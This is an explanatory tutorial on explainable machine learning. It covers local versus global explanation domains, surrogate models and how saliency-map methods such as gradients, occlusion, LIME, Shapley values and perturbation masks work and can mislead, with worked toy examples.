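# Explaining a model on one instance or on the whole dataset

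## What is the domain of an explanation?

Explainable machine learning is the study of how to describe what a trained model does in terms a person can follow. The field exists because nobody writes the rules of a modern image classifier by hand. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers inside the model until its outputs fit a collection of labelled examples, and a person can learn very little by reading those numbers. Researchers therefore explain the model after training, often by running it on chosen inputs and summarising how the outputs change.

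A classifier for objects in photographs is a function, f, that takes an image x and returns a score for each class, such as "dog" or "bicycle". Someone who uses it may want to know why one photo got a high score for "dog", or what sort of photo gets a high dog score in general. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schwalbe and Finzel, 2021), which draws on more than 50 surveys of the field, gives the usual names for these two kinds of explanation. A local explanation accounts for an individual decision, and a global explanation accounts for the model and its logic as a whole.

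The *explanation domain* is the set of inputs, or the probability distribution over inputs, on which an explanation has to describe the model's behaviour. The domain of a *single-instance explanation* is one input and perturbed copies of it, in which some part has been removed, blurred, replaced or covered in noise. The domain of a *dataset-level explanation* is the whole dataset, or the distribution that the data came from.

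### Explanations as predictions

An explanation is a claim about a model f, and it can be wrong. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, accordingly define an explanation as a rule that predicts how a black box (a model that one can run but not usefully read) responds to certain inputs. For example, if f is a robin detector that outputs +1 for "robin" and −1 otherwise, one explanation is the rule "f outputs +1 exactly when the image shows a robin". This rule is only approximately true because the detector makes mistakes. Fong and Vedaldi measure a rule's faithfulness by its expected prediction error, the probability that it fails on an image drawn at random. Here that is the detector's own error rate, and they concede that the rule is not very insightful to anyone who already knew f's purpose.

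The rule's error on inputs drawn at random is undefined until someone picks a distribution to draw them from. Suppose the detector is wrong on 2% of the photos in a birdwatchers' archive and on 30% of the frames from a garden camera at dusk. The rule's error can then be anything from 2% to 30%, depending on how one mixes the two sources, and nothing about f determines which figure is right.

A badly chosen distribution can also make a rule trivially true. Under another of Fong and Vedaldi's rules, f gives the same output for any two images that are rotations of each other. If pairs of images are drawn independently, the chance of drawing an image and its own rotated copy is zero. The rule then holds with probability 1, even for a detector that fails on every tilted robin. Fong and Vedaldi avoid this by computing the error only over pairs of images that are rotations of each other.

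The same idea gives a recipe for constructing explanations. Choose a family G of simple models, such as straight lines, short lists of rules or small decision trees. Choose a loss ℓ that measures how far apart two outputs are, for instance the squared difference. Choose a domain D. Then find the model g in G that minimises

> E[ ℓ( f(x), g(x) ) ], with x drawn from D,

where E stands for the average over D. The resulting g is a *surrogate model*, a simple stand-in that imitates f on D. Whatever average loss remains is a measure of how unfaithful it is there.

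Burkart and Huber (2020), in *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning*, write this as an average over a set of inputs. They get a global surrogate by averaging over training data and a local one by averaging over neighbours of a single input. Fossemò, Mignosi and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning*, fit logical rules to neural networks that predict people's taste in recipes. They state the definition for an arbitrary region of the input space and limit the complexity of g, since a surrogate as complicated as f would be no easier to read. Their "global" and "local" explanations differ only in the region, which is the part of the input space that matters for the task in the global case and everything within a distance r of one chosen input in the local case.

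For the image classifier, let D be one dog photo and a few thousand copies of it with different patches blurred out. A linear g fitted there gives each patch a weight, and a picture of those weights is one kind of saliency map. Let D be the entire training set, and g might be a small decision tree fitted to f's outputs on every image in it. (The tree would need features such as "has fur" to split on, because a tree over raw pixels is hopeless to read.)

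### Two correct lines for one curve

A function of one variable shows how much two such explanations can differ. Let f(x) = x², let G be the set of straight lines, and use squared error.

When inputs are spread evenly from 0.4 to 0.6, the best linear fit to x² has slope 1. This slope is the covariance of x and x² divided by the variance of x. If x = 0.5 + u, with u spread evenly from −0.1 to 0.1, then x² = 0.25 + u + u². The u² term is symmetric about zero, so it adds nothing to the covariance, and the u term adds exactly the variance of u. The tangent at 0.5 also has slope 1, so Fong and Vedaldi's formula for local explanations, a first-order Taylor expansion, would return the same slope. Near 0.5, raising x a little raises the output by about the same amount.

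When the inputs are spread evenly from −1 to 1, the output x² falls as x increases to 0 and then rises by the same amount, so the covariance between x and x² is zero. The best-fitting line is therefore flat, at a height of 1/3, the average of x² over the interval, and x has no overall linear effect on this domain.

| Line | Average squared error, inputs from 0.4 to 0.6 | Average squared error, inputs from −1 to 1 |
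|---|---|---|
| y = x − 0.247, fitted on 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.000009 | 0.76 |
| y = 1/3, fitted on −1 to 1 | 0.0097 | 0.089 |

Each line is the best one available on its own domain and does badly on the other, even though there was no mistake in the fitting. We can only say whether a higher x means a higher output after specifying the domain.

The best line can still fit poorly, though. The flat line's error of 0.089 equals the variance of x² on that interval, so the line accounts for none of the variation in the output. A reader who learns only that the slope is zero might conclude that f does not depend on x, when x fully determines the output. An explanation therefore has to include its error as well as its domain.

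The two lines conflict only because a line is simpler than the curve. If f were a straight line, the fit would return f on both domains. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, make this point for surrogates in general and conclude that looking for the "best" explanation is futile without first specifying the neighbourhood it should cover.

Something similar happens with neural networks. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, trained a small network to separate two interlocking crescents of points and picked 50 inputs where the network was almost exactly undecided. Around each input, Burger scattered random perturbed copies and fitted a logistic surrogate, a simple model that outputs a probability and divides the plane with a straight boundary. The average squared gap between the surrogate's probability and the network's was 0.0536 over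 all the copies, but about twice as large, 0.1094, over those within 0.3 of the original input. Only 4.3% of the copies were that close. Another 78.3% were more than 0.7 away, where the surrogate fit the network well, and they dominated the average.

A surrogate built to explain one decision can get most of its good score from inputs far from that decision. The factor of two comes from a two-dimensional toy example with every input on the boundary between classes, so it should not be expected to hold for other models. But an average over any domain gives more weight to the regions that hold most of the inputs. Burger therefore distinguishes the distribution used to fit a surrogate from the distribution used to score it, and the score measures agreement only on the second.

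### Local, global and in between

Authors use several names for local and global explanations. *Interpretable machine learning* (2019), a review of definitions and methods, calls them "prediction-level" and "dataset-level". The domain can be any set of inputs, although both pairs of terms suggest only two options.

A subgroup falls between one instance and the whole dataset. The same review reproduces a list of seven if-then rules, learned from the records of 12,586 patients, for estimating stroke risk in patients with atrial fibrillation. The first rule gives a risk of 58.9% to anyone over 60 with hemiplegia (paralysis of one side of the body). A doctor could use that rule to explain one patient's estimate, but it covers every patient who meets both conditions, and no one else.

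One can also split a large domain into pieces. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) warns that a global surrogate may hide distinct regimes in the model's behaviour, and describes hybrids that blend several local surrogates. For x² on the interval from −1 to 1, fitting a separate line on each side of zero gives slopes of −1 and 1. The error falls from 0.089 to about 0.006, but there are now two lines to read instead of one.

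"Local" can also refer to a small change in the input, and this second meaning causes confusion. A method that explains a single image may change the pixels by infinitesimal amounts, as a gradient does, or it may delete whole features. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, calls the small changes local perturbations and the deletions global perturbations, but classes both under local explanation methods. The size of the change and the number of instances are separate choices. An explanation fitted to copies of one dog photo, each with half its area greyed out, is still a single-instance explanation.

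### Domain and form

The form of an explanation, such as a heat map, a list of rules or a handful of pictures, does not reliably indicate whether it explains a single instance or the whole dataset. In *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability*, Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016) proposed showing people prototypes (typical examples) together with criticisms (examples that the prototypes represent badly). Their purpose was at the dataset level, to help people understand complex data distributions. Yet Burkart and Huber list both prototypes and criticisms as local explanations.

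The two papers describe different uses. In Burkart and Huber's, someone explains one decision by showing similar examples beside it. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) gives the example of a tumour that a model classifies as malignant because the model represents it much like certain other tumours. To find those tumours, one runs the new case through the network, records the activity of its hidden layers, and retrieves the cases with the most similar activity. A different patient would get different examples, so the explanation applies to one input even though the examples may come from anywhere in the dataset.

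The format of an explanation does not reveal its domain. A number for each feature can describe how much the feature contributes to a single prediction or across a dataset. A decision tree printed in full covers every input, but Burkart and Huber count the path that one input takes through the tree as a local explanation. To find the domain, one has to ask which inputs would count as evidence against the explanation.

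### Model and data

A summary of a dataset can also be mistaken for a dataset-level explanation of the model f. Suppose somebody selects twenty typical dog photos from a labelled collection, using only the images and the human labels. These photos describe the data rather than f, because the selection would be the same for any other classifier. To explain f, the selection has to depend on f, for instance by being drawn from the photos that f labels as dogs.

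Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, draw this distinction mathematically. A statistic of a dataset, such as a mean, takes the data and returns a few numbers. An explanation is a statistic of a function f. It always takes f and returns a few numbers, and it may also depend on a probability distribution and on a particular point. For example, the derivative of f needs f and a point, while the generalisation error, the average loss on new data, needs f and a distribution.

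Faithfulness to f is also different from truth about the world. *Interpretable machine learning* describes a model trained on 14,199 patients to predict deaths from pneumonia. The model predicted a lower risk of death if a patient had asthma. An explanation that reports this is faithful because it correctly predicts the model's outputs. It also matches the records, in which more asthma patients survived because hospitals had treated them aggressively. But asthma actually makes pneumonia more dangerous, so a hospital that used the model to decide whom to admit would have turned away people in danger. The researchers caught the problem because the model was readable and they could see the effect it had learned. An explanation that changed the asthma effect to match medical knowledge would have looked more sensible but been less faithful.

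## How do one image and its altered copies produce a saliency map?

A saliency map assigns a number to every pixel or region of one photo and displays the numbers as a heat map. A program computes these numbers by making altered copies of the photo and recording how the model's score for one class changes. The five methods here differ in how they alter the copies and how they summarise the resulting scores. Either difference can change the map completely, even when the model and the photo stay the same.

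### The gradient

The gradient uses the smallest alterations possible. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, motivate it with a linear model. If the score of class c for an image I is S_c(I) = wᵀI + b, every pixel value has its own weight in w, and a pixel with a large weight counts for a lot. A deep network is not linear, but close to a particular image I₀ a linear function approximates it:

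> S_c(I) ≈ wᵀI + b, with w = ∂S_c/∂I evaluated at I₀.

Here w is the gradient. Each entry is the rate at which the score changes as one pixel value increases by a tiny amount. For a greyscale image, the map shows the absolute value of each entry. For a colour image, each pixel has three entries, one per channel, and the map shows the largest of their absolute values.

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so changing each one slightly in turn would take 150,528 runs of the network. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients during training, finds every entry of the gradient in a single backward pass, without creating the altered copies.

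Simonyan and colleagues used their maps to draw boxes around objects and entered a 2013 contest in locating objects. Their error rate of 46.4% was respectable for a network trained only on class labels, not boxes, though the winner's was 29.9%. The result shows that the maps tend to highlight objects. It is weaker evidence that they highlight what the network relies on, since a network can also rely on the background.

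Fong and Vedaldi use the same linear model to argue against the gradient map. The model's gradient is w for every image, so every image gets the same map. Suppose the score is 3x₁ + x₂, where each pixel runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white). In an image with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, the whole score comes from the second pixel, but the gradient is (3, 1), which marks the first pixel as more important.

The gradient correctly shows which pixel would change the score most if altered. In a linear model, that pixel is the same for every image, so reading the gradient as a map of the evidence in this particular photo is a mistake.

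Fong and Vedaldi instead vary a mask m, whose values run from 0 (deleted) to 1 (kept). They multiply the image x₀ by the mask and take the gradient with respect to the mask. When nothing has been deleted, the result is ∇f(x₀) ⊙ x₀, the gradient times the image, pixel by pixel. For the linear model, this gives the desired answers, (0, 1) for the first image and (3, 0) for its reverse. But deleting a pixel means painting it black, so a black pixel always gets zero, which is a problem for a photo of a black dog. For nonlinear networks, Fong and Vedaldi optimise a mask that deletes whole areas.

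Gradient maps of real networks are also noisy, because the gradient can fluctuate sharply between nearly identical images. SmoothGrad makes many copies of the photo, adds random noise to each, and averages their gradients. The textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* gives the usual settings as 50 copies, with noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values.

Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021) proved in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* that with Gaussian noise, this average of gradients converges to the slope of a linear surrogate fitted to the scores of the same noisy copies. If the noise has variance σ², the slope for pixel i is the covariance of the score and that pixel, divided by σ². The slopes of the two lines for x² were also a covariance divided by a variance.

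### Covering one region at a time

Occlusion makes a large change to one region and leaves the rest alone. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across a photo and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. The attribution of a region R is the drop in the score:

> a(R) = f(x) − f(x with R covered).

In one photo, a Pomeranian has a ball. The network predicted "pomeranian" for most positions of the square, but "tennis ball" when the square hid the dog's face and left the ball visible. In a photo of a car, the strongest feature in a late layer responded to the text on the car, but the class probability was most sensitive to the wheel, so looking at the network's internal activity would have suggested the wrong region.

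Occlusion is the simplest of a large family of methods that explain a model by removing features. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) describes 26 of these methods by three choices: how to remove a feature, which behaviour of the model to measure, and how to summarise each feature's influence. Occlusion, LIME, Shapley values and Fong and Vedaldi's masks can all measure the model's score for one image, and they differ mainly in how they summarise each feature's influence on it.

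A saliency map can depend heavily on how the scores of the altered copies are summarized. Suppose a photo has three regions, a dog's head, its body and some grass, and the dog score is 0.9 if the head or the body is visible and 0.1 otherwise. Covering only the head leaves the score at 0.9 because the body is still visible, and covering only the body leaves it at 0.9 because the head is. Covering the grass doesn't change the score either. Occlusion therefore gives all three regions a value of 0, so the map is blank even though the dog is the only reason for the high score.

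### Random subsets and a linear fit

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, hides many regions at once in random combinations. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed it, and Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, set out what its standard software does with a photo:

1. Divide the photo into superpixels, which are patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. A photo typically has around 100.
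2. Switch each superpixel on or off with probability 1/2, and paint every "off" superpixel in its own average colour. Make 1,000 such copies.
3. Run the model on each copy and record the class score.
4. Give each copy a weight, which is larger the fewer superpixels are off.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts the score from the list of superpixels that are on. Its coefficients are the attributions.

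In symbols, LIME returns the surrogate

> ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g), where L = Σ π_x(z) · ( f(z) − g(z′) )².

Each z is an altered copy, and z′ is its list of ones and zeros. The weight π_x(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²) shrinks as the distance D between the copy and the original grows. Ω(g) penalizes complicated surrogates. Ribeiro and colleagues used it to cap the number of superpixels with a non-zero coefficient, so that a person could understand the result.

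"Why Should I Trust You?" applies LIME to a photo that Google's Inception network labelled "electric guitar" with probability 0.32, ahead of "acoustic guitar" (0.24) and "Labrador" (0.21). The guitar was acoustic. The superpixels LIME highlighted for "electric guitar" included the fretboard, which makes the error understandable. LIME fits a separate model for each class, so each class gets its own map.

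The three-region photo has only eight possible copies, so we can fit all of them. We first give them equal weights. The four copies that show the head all score 0.9. The four without it score 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, an average of 0.5. The head's coefficient is the difference, 0.4, and the body's is also 0.4 by the same calculation. Copies with and without grass both average 0.7, so the grass's coefficient is 0.

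Occlusion gave the head 0 because it compared only copies that still contained the body. The linear fit also uses copies without the body, where the head raises the score by 0.8. Averaging 0 and 0.8 gives 0.4.

The linear surrogate fits poorly, though. Its constant term is 0.3, so it predicts 1.1 with head and body both visible, 0.7 with only one of them and 0.3 with neither, each off by 0.2. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a linear surrogate may be unfaithful even close to the original image, and suggest estimating its faithfulness on the altered copies and showing the user the result.

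LIME's weights change the answer again. With the standard formula and settings that Garreau and Mardaoui give, a fit to the eight copies assigns about 0.18 to the head, 0.18 to the body and −0.01 to the grass. The weights favour copies that are nearly whole, and in those a visible head usually makes up for a hidden body, and vice versa. As the weights get more concentrated near the original photo, the coefficients shrink towards the zeros that occlusion gives. The person who sets the width of the weighting function therefore decides how local the explanation is.

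### Averaging over all orders

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payment among players who earned it together. Here the regions are the players and the score is the payment. Start with every region hidden, reveal the regions one at a time in some order, and note how much the score rises when region i appears. The Shapley value of region i is its average rise over all possible orders. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, write it as

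> φ_i = Σ over S ⊆ F∖{i} of [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] · [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ],

where F is the set of all regions, S is a set that does not contain i, and f(S) is the score when only the regions in S are visible. The factor with the factorials is the share of orders in which exactly the regions in S come before i.

The three regions can be ordered in six ways. In three of these orders, the head comes before the body and raises the score from 0.1 to 0.9. In the other three, the body has already raised the score, and the head adds nothing. So the head's value is half of 0.8, or 0.4. The body also gets 0.4, and the grass gets 0.

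These match the coefficients of the equally weighted fit, but the constant term is different. For Shapley values it is 0.1, the score with everything hidden, and adding the values to it gives exactly the photo's score: 0.1 + 0.4 + 0.4 + 0 = 0.9. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. They prove that Shapley values are the only attributions of this additive form that have it together with missingness and consistency. Missingness means that any feature absent from the start gets zero. Consistency means that if a model changes so that a region contributes at least as much as before in every combination, the region's attribution cannot fall.

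The Shapley values match the linear fit here only because just two regions matter. *Kernel Banzhaf* (2024) shows that a linear fit over all subsets can instead return the Banzhaf value, another quantity from game theory, which averages a region's contribution over all subsets with equal weight. Suppose the three regions were head, body and tail, and any one of them were enough for 0.9. The Shapley values would be about 0.27 each and add up to 0.8, while the equally weighted fit would give 0.2 each, for a total of 0.6.

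The gap grows when a model needs many regions at once. Garreau and Mardaoui studied a detector that outputs 1 if every pixel of a certain shape is bright and 0 otherwise. When the shape spans p superpixels, LIME gives each of them about 1/2^(p−1). With four superpixels, each gets about 1/8 from LIME, 1/4 from the Shapley value and 1 from occlusion.

Exact Shapley values require the score of every subset, and 100 superpixels have about 10³⁰ subsets. Lundberg and Lee's shortcut, Kernel SHAP, keeps LIME's linear fit but drops the penalty Ω and replaces the weights. If M is the number of regions and |z′| the number that are visible, the weight of a copy is

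> π(z′) = (M − 1) / [ (M choose |z′|) · |z′| · (M − |z′|) ].

The weight is infinite for the whole photo and for the fully hidden one, so the surrogate must match the model exactly on both. Fitting the surrogate to all subsets gives the Shapley values, but in practice one fits it to a sample of the subsets. These weights are large for both nearly whole and nearly empty copies, whereas LIME's own weights are large only for nearly whole ones.

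The uniqueness proof does not determine what should replace a hidden region. Lundberg and Lee define f(S) as the expected score over what the hidden regions might contain, given the visible ones. That is hard to compute, so Kernel SHAP by default fills in hidden regions from fixed reference data. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that this assumes features are independent. Regions of a photo are not independent, since the region next to a dog's neck usually shows its head.

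The choice matters even for a linear model, where the Shapley value of pixel j is w_j(x_j − E[x_j]), with E[x_j] the pixel's average value, while Fong and Vedaldi's product is w_j x_j. The Shapley value can be nonzero for a black pixel, where x_j = 0 and the product is always zero, but it is zero for a pixel of exactly average brightness.

### The smallest deletion

Fong and Vedaldi replace the average over many subsets with a search for one informative subset. Their "deletion game" looks for the smallest area whose removal makes the class score collapse:

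> m* = argmin over m of λ‖1 − m‖₁ + f_c(Φ(x₀; m)).

The operation Φ damages the photo wherever the mask is low, by blurring it, adding noise or filling it with a constant colour. f_c is the score of the damaged photo, and λ is the penalty for each deleted pixel. The search starts from a circular mask and improves it over 300 steps, using the gradient of the score at each step. LIME and occlusion need only the model's outputs, so they also work when its gradients are unavailable.

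If a mask can take any shape, the search tends to produce fine patterns that disrupt the network's prediction without hiding anything. Fong and Vedaldi therefore use a coarse grid of 28 by 28 cells, penalise abrupt changes between neighbouring cells and randomly shift the mask during the search. These restrictions make the masks work poorly on very small objects.

A "preservation game" instead looks for the smallest area that is enough to keep the score high. The two games can have different answers. In the three-region photo, with regions of equal size, the smallest effective deletion is the head and the body together. The smallest area that is enough to keep the score high is either the head or the body alone, and the objective doesn't favour either one.

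A mask is an edit to the photo, so anyone can apply it and check how the score changes. In a photo of a truck, another saliency method had highlighted the back bumper. When Fong and Vedaldi blurred a box around the bumper, the truck score rose from 0.717 to 0.850. Blurring a box based on their own mask lowered the score substantially. This is a fair test of whether a region supports the score, although it favours their method, which optimises the quantity being tested.

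### What the map leaves out

All of these maps show which parts of this image affect this score, but not how the parts work together. We can compare the original rule, in which either the head or the body is enough for 0.9, with a model that gives 0.9 only if both are visible. The numbers are for head, body and grass, in that order.

| Method | Either is enough | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0, 0, 0 | 0.8, 0.8, 0 |
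| LIME, standard weights | 0.18, 0.18, −0.01 | 0.62, 0.62, 0.01 |
| Linear fit, equal weights | 0.4, 0.4, 0 | 0.4, 0.4, 0 |
| Shapley values | 0.4, 0.4, 0 | 0.4, 0.4, 0 |
| Smallest deletion | head and body | head or body |
| Smallest preserved area | head or body | head and body |

The two models have identical Shapley values, so a reader could not tell from the Shapley map whether hiding the dog's head would change the answer. Occlusion tests this directly, but its map in the first column is blank, which makes the dog look irrelevant when it is not.

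A map also doesn't show why a region matters. When Fong and Vedaldi explained the label "chocolate sauce" for one photo, the mask highlighted a spoon rather than the jar of sauce. They blurred each by hand and confirmed that the spoon mattered more. To find out why, they had to look at other images. The training photos for "chocolate sauce" seemed to contain more spoons than jars, which would make the spoon a shortcut.

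Some reasons for a prediction cannot appear in a map of regions. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photos "retro". The tone covers the whole photo, so no set of superpixels accounts for the label.

A map of one image also doesn't predict what will happen with another. Suppose the dog's head is out of the frame in a second photo, and either part is still enough for the model. Occlusion now gives the body 0.8 instead of 0, and its Shapley value doubles from 0.4 to 0.8. Both values rise because the head is no longer there to substitute for the body, even though the model is the same.

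### Recent versions

Recent work mostly keeps these algorithms and changes how the copies are made. A photo with dozens of flat-coloured patches is unlike the images the model was trained on, so the model's response to it may have little to do with its normal behaviour. Covert and colleagues argue that removing part of an image is consistent with the rules of probability only if the gap is filled with what would plausibly be there, given the rest of the image. Image-generating models can now approximate this.

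In *Inpainting Insights*, Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026) ran LIME with an inpainting model, a network that fills holes in photos. On a photo labelled "band-aid", they first tried eight ways of painting over superpixels with a plain colour. None of these ranked the band-aid first, but inpainting did. The inpainting model sometimes rebuilt the object it was supposed to remove. In a photo of rose hips, it painted the hips back in from the few pixels left at the edges of the hole, so the researchers enlarged each hole by several pixels.

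Over 100 photos, inpainting improved the maps modestly. A map gets a lower, and therefore better, quality score if the network still recognises the object in a small crop around the highlighted area. The average score was −1.82 with inpainting (and holes enlarged by three pixels) and −1.63 with plain LIME, while the middle half of plain LIME's scores ran from −2.31 to −1.19. Inpainting took about 12 seconds per photo instead of 4, and its results were slightly less consistent across repeated runs.

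More realistic copies did not reliably produce better maps. By a standard similarity measure, copies from an older inpainting model were less like real photos than copies with LIME's flat patches, yet the maps made with that model scored about as well as plain LIME's.

*Beyond Attribution* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) also changes the regions. It uses one large model to outline whole objects and another to remove them, then runs LIME or Kernel SHAP on the results. The paper's test hides the highest-ranked regions step by step and averages the fall in the model's probability. Across image classifiers and text models together, the average fall increased by about 0.16 for LIME and 0.15 for Kernel SHAP. With Qwen2.5-VL, a model that answers questions about images, the average fall for LIME rose from 0.25 to 0.41. Part of the gain may come from larger deletions, because a whole object usually covers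 more of a photo than one superpixel does.

Users of plain LIME also adjust its domain, sometimes without much comment. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) applies LIME to networks that predict how authentic people find an image, using 1,200 copies per image and a 70% chance of keeping each superpixel. In the three-region photo, the 70% chance alone would lower the head's coefficient in an unweighted fit from 0.4 to 0.24, because the body is present more often. For medical scans, *XAI-CLIP* (2026) reports that random masks over the whole image often gave diffuse maps, and proposes using a region of interest to guide the alterations. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) compares ways of dividing images of documents, where patches of similar colour may not match any unit a reader would recognise.

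For Shapley values, the main problem is still the number of subsets. *PolySHAP* (2026) adds terms for combinations of features to Kernel SHAP's linear fit and gets more accurate estimates from a sample of subsets. The extra terms help with the three-region photo, where no linear formula fits all eight scores. Let h and b stand for the head and body, each 1 if visible and 0 if hidden. Then 0.1 + 0.8h + 0.8b − 0.8hb fits the scores exactly. Splitting the last term equally between the head and the body leaves each with its Shapley value, 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. *ShaplEIG* (2026) instead tries to choose more informative subsets to test, which is useful when each run of the model takes a lot of compute.

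Models that answer in sentences have no single class score to explain. In *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?*, Xing, Kuo and colleagues (2025) adapted learned masks to these models. They compare the probability of each word fragment in the answer with and without a full blur over the image, and keep only the fragments that depend on the image. When a model names Leonardo da Vinci as the painter of a picture, most of the name follows from its first few letters, so only the start depends much on the picture. They add up the log-probabilities of the remaining fragments to get a score, then learn one mask for which deleting the marked region lowers the score and keeping only that region restores it.

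In tests of the method on several models, using a larger language model did not much change which parts of the image mattered. Some correct answers depended on irrelevant parts of the image. Others hardly depended on the image at all. On one benchmark, blurring the whole image cut the probability of LLaVA-1.5's answer by less than 30% in a quarter of cases. A saliency map for such an answer still highlights some part of the image, so it makes sense to measure the effect of blurring the whole image before interpreting the map.

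## What can make a saliency map misleading?

A correctly computed saliency map can still give the reader a false idea of the model. The altered copies of the input may cover changes the reader does not care about, or look so odd that the model reacts to them in ways it never would in normal use. A dishonest developer can exploit these odd copies to hide what a model does. Some maps depend so little on the network that scrambling its weights barely changes them.

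### Eight methods and one linear fit

Han and colleagues attribute the disagreement between saliency methods to the altered copies of the input that each method uses. They prove that eight popular methods all fit a linear model g to the model f around one input, x₀. The methods differ only in these copies, which make up the *neighbourhood*, and in the loss they minimise.

Most of the eight methods appeared in the dog photo example. C-LIME is a variant of LIME that adds Gaussian noise instead of hiding regions. Integrated gradients fades the photo in from black, averages the gradients along the way and multiplies the average by the photo.

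| Method | Copies | What g has to match |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | The input plus Gaussian noise, as the noise shrinks to nothing | The gradient of f |
| SmoothGrad | The input plus Gaussian noise | The gradient of f |
| C-LIME | The input plus Gaussian noise | The score |
| Integrated gradients | The input times a random number from 0 to 1 | The gradient of f |
| Gradient times input | The input times a number just below 1 | The gradient of f |
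| LIME | The input without a random set of features, with more weight on nearly whole copies | The score |
| Kernel SHAP | The input without a random set of features, with Shapley weights | The score |
| Occlusion | The input without one feature | The drop in the score |

Occlusion fits the unification only if g predicts the drop in the score instead of the score itself. Several well-known methods, including Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation, do not fit it at all.

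Even when f is linear with weights w, the methods give two different results. The gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME return w, while the other five return w times the input, feature by feature. Methods that only keep or delete features can also miss an effect completely. For example, f(x) = sin(πx) is 0 at both x = 1 and x = 0, so deleting x at x₀ = 1 appears to do nothing, even though the gradient there is −π.

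### The no-free-lunch theorem

Han and colleagues also prove that no explanation is good on every neighbourhood unless the simple model can reproduce f. Let d(f, G) be the smallest worst-case loss that any model in the family G can achieve over all inputs:

> d(f, G) = min over g in G of max over x of ℓ( f(x), g(x) ).

If an explanation g* has a loss of at most ε everywhere on one neighbourhood, then by the theorem its largest loss on some other neighbourhood is at least d(f, G).

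The proof starts from the input x_adv where g* has its highest loss. That loss is at least d(f, G), because no member of G has a smaller worst-case loss than d(f, G). The new neighbourhood is the set of points on the straight line from x₀ to x_adv. It contains x_adv, so g* fails on it.

For f(x) = x² on the interval from −1 to 1, the straight line with the smallest worst-case error is y = 1/2. It is off by 1/2 at −1, 0 and 1, so d(f, G) = 0.25 with squared error. The line fitted near 0.5, y = x − 0.247, does worst at x = −1, where it predicts −1.247 instead of 1, giving a squared error of about 5.05, far above 0.25. The neighbourhood in the proof runs from 0.5 to −1.

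The theorem is weaker than its name suggests, because it concerns the largest error on a neighbourhood, not the average, and the neighbourhood can be as large as needed to include a counterexample. An explanation might still hold on every neighbourhood a particular user cares about. If f belongs to G, then d(f, G) = 0 and the theorem is vacuous.

The experiments are more useful in practice. Han and colleagues used two tables of numbers rather than photos. One had 2,938 records of life expectancy by country and year, with 20 features, and the other had 9,871 applications for home-equity credit, with 24 features. They trained one linear or logistic model and three neural networks on each dataset, then explained predictions for 100 test points. They ran seven of the methods both with standard software and as linear fits, and the two versions gave very similar explanations. When the model was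 linear, the gradient and SmoothGrad recovered its weights and the deletion methods did not, as the theory predicts.

They then compared how well each method identifies unimportant features by disturbing the lowest-ranked ones and measuring how much the prediction changed. When they set those features to zero, LIME, Kernel SHAP, occlusion, integrated gradients and gradient times input did best. When they added Gaussian noise instead, the gradient and SmoothGrad did best. The choice of test therefore strongly affects which method does best. Many papers evaluate saliency maps by deleting the top-ranked regions, which favours methods that work by deletion.

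A good score is also not enough to decide which map to believe. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) applies three gradient-based methods to neural networks that plan vehicle routes one stop at a time. With the plain gradient, disturbing the highest-ranked stop changed the network's decision in roughly half of all steps. The three methods' rates were within 0.02 of each other, but the methods disagreed about which family of inputs mattered. As of 2026, methods still disagree, and a user has to decide which changes to the input the map should describe.

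### Copies unlike real photos

Copies with flat-coloured patches are off-distribution, so a map can accurately describe how f behaves on them and still mislead readers about how f behaves on ordinary photos.

Fong and Vedaldi found an extreme version of this when they let a program search freely for the smallest damaging mask. In a photo of a cup, the mask added intricate swirls along the rim, and the network no longer recognised the cup. In another photo, the mask was supposed to delete a pole, but it left the pole intact and added sharp, unnatural shapes to the sky.

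The search had found real weaknesses of the network. Neural networks have many inputs that trigger nonsensical outputs, and a search for the most damaging edit tends to find one. Fong and Vedaldi did not dispute that these artefacts are part of f's behaviour, but they wanted to explain f under normal operating conditions, where such images are very unlikely to appear.

The coarse grid for the mask was one remedy. The penalty on abrupt changes and the random shifts enter the objective of the deletion game:

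> minimise λ₁‖1 − m‖₁ + λ₂ Σ |∇m|³ + E[ f_c(Φ(shifted x₀; m)) ].

The middle term stops fine lines from forming in the mask. The last term averages the class score over shifts of up to three pixels, so a pattern that works only at one exact position loses its effect. The standard form of damage is blur, because constant colours and noise create sharp contrasts more easily.

To check that the masks no longer depended on fine detail, the researchers smoothed them further, turned them into on-or-off shapes and applied them to 5,000 photos. The scores fell quickly whether they filled the shapes with blur, noise or a constant colour. This is decent evidence that the masks had found regions that matter, although a photo with a blurred hole in it still looks unnatural.

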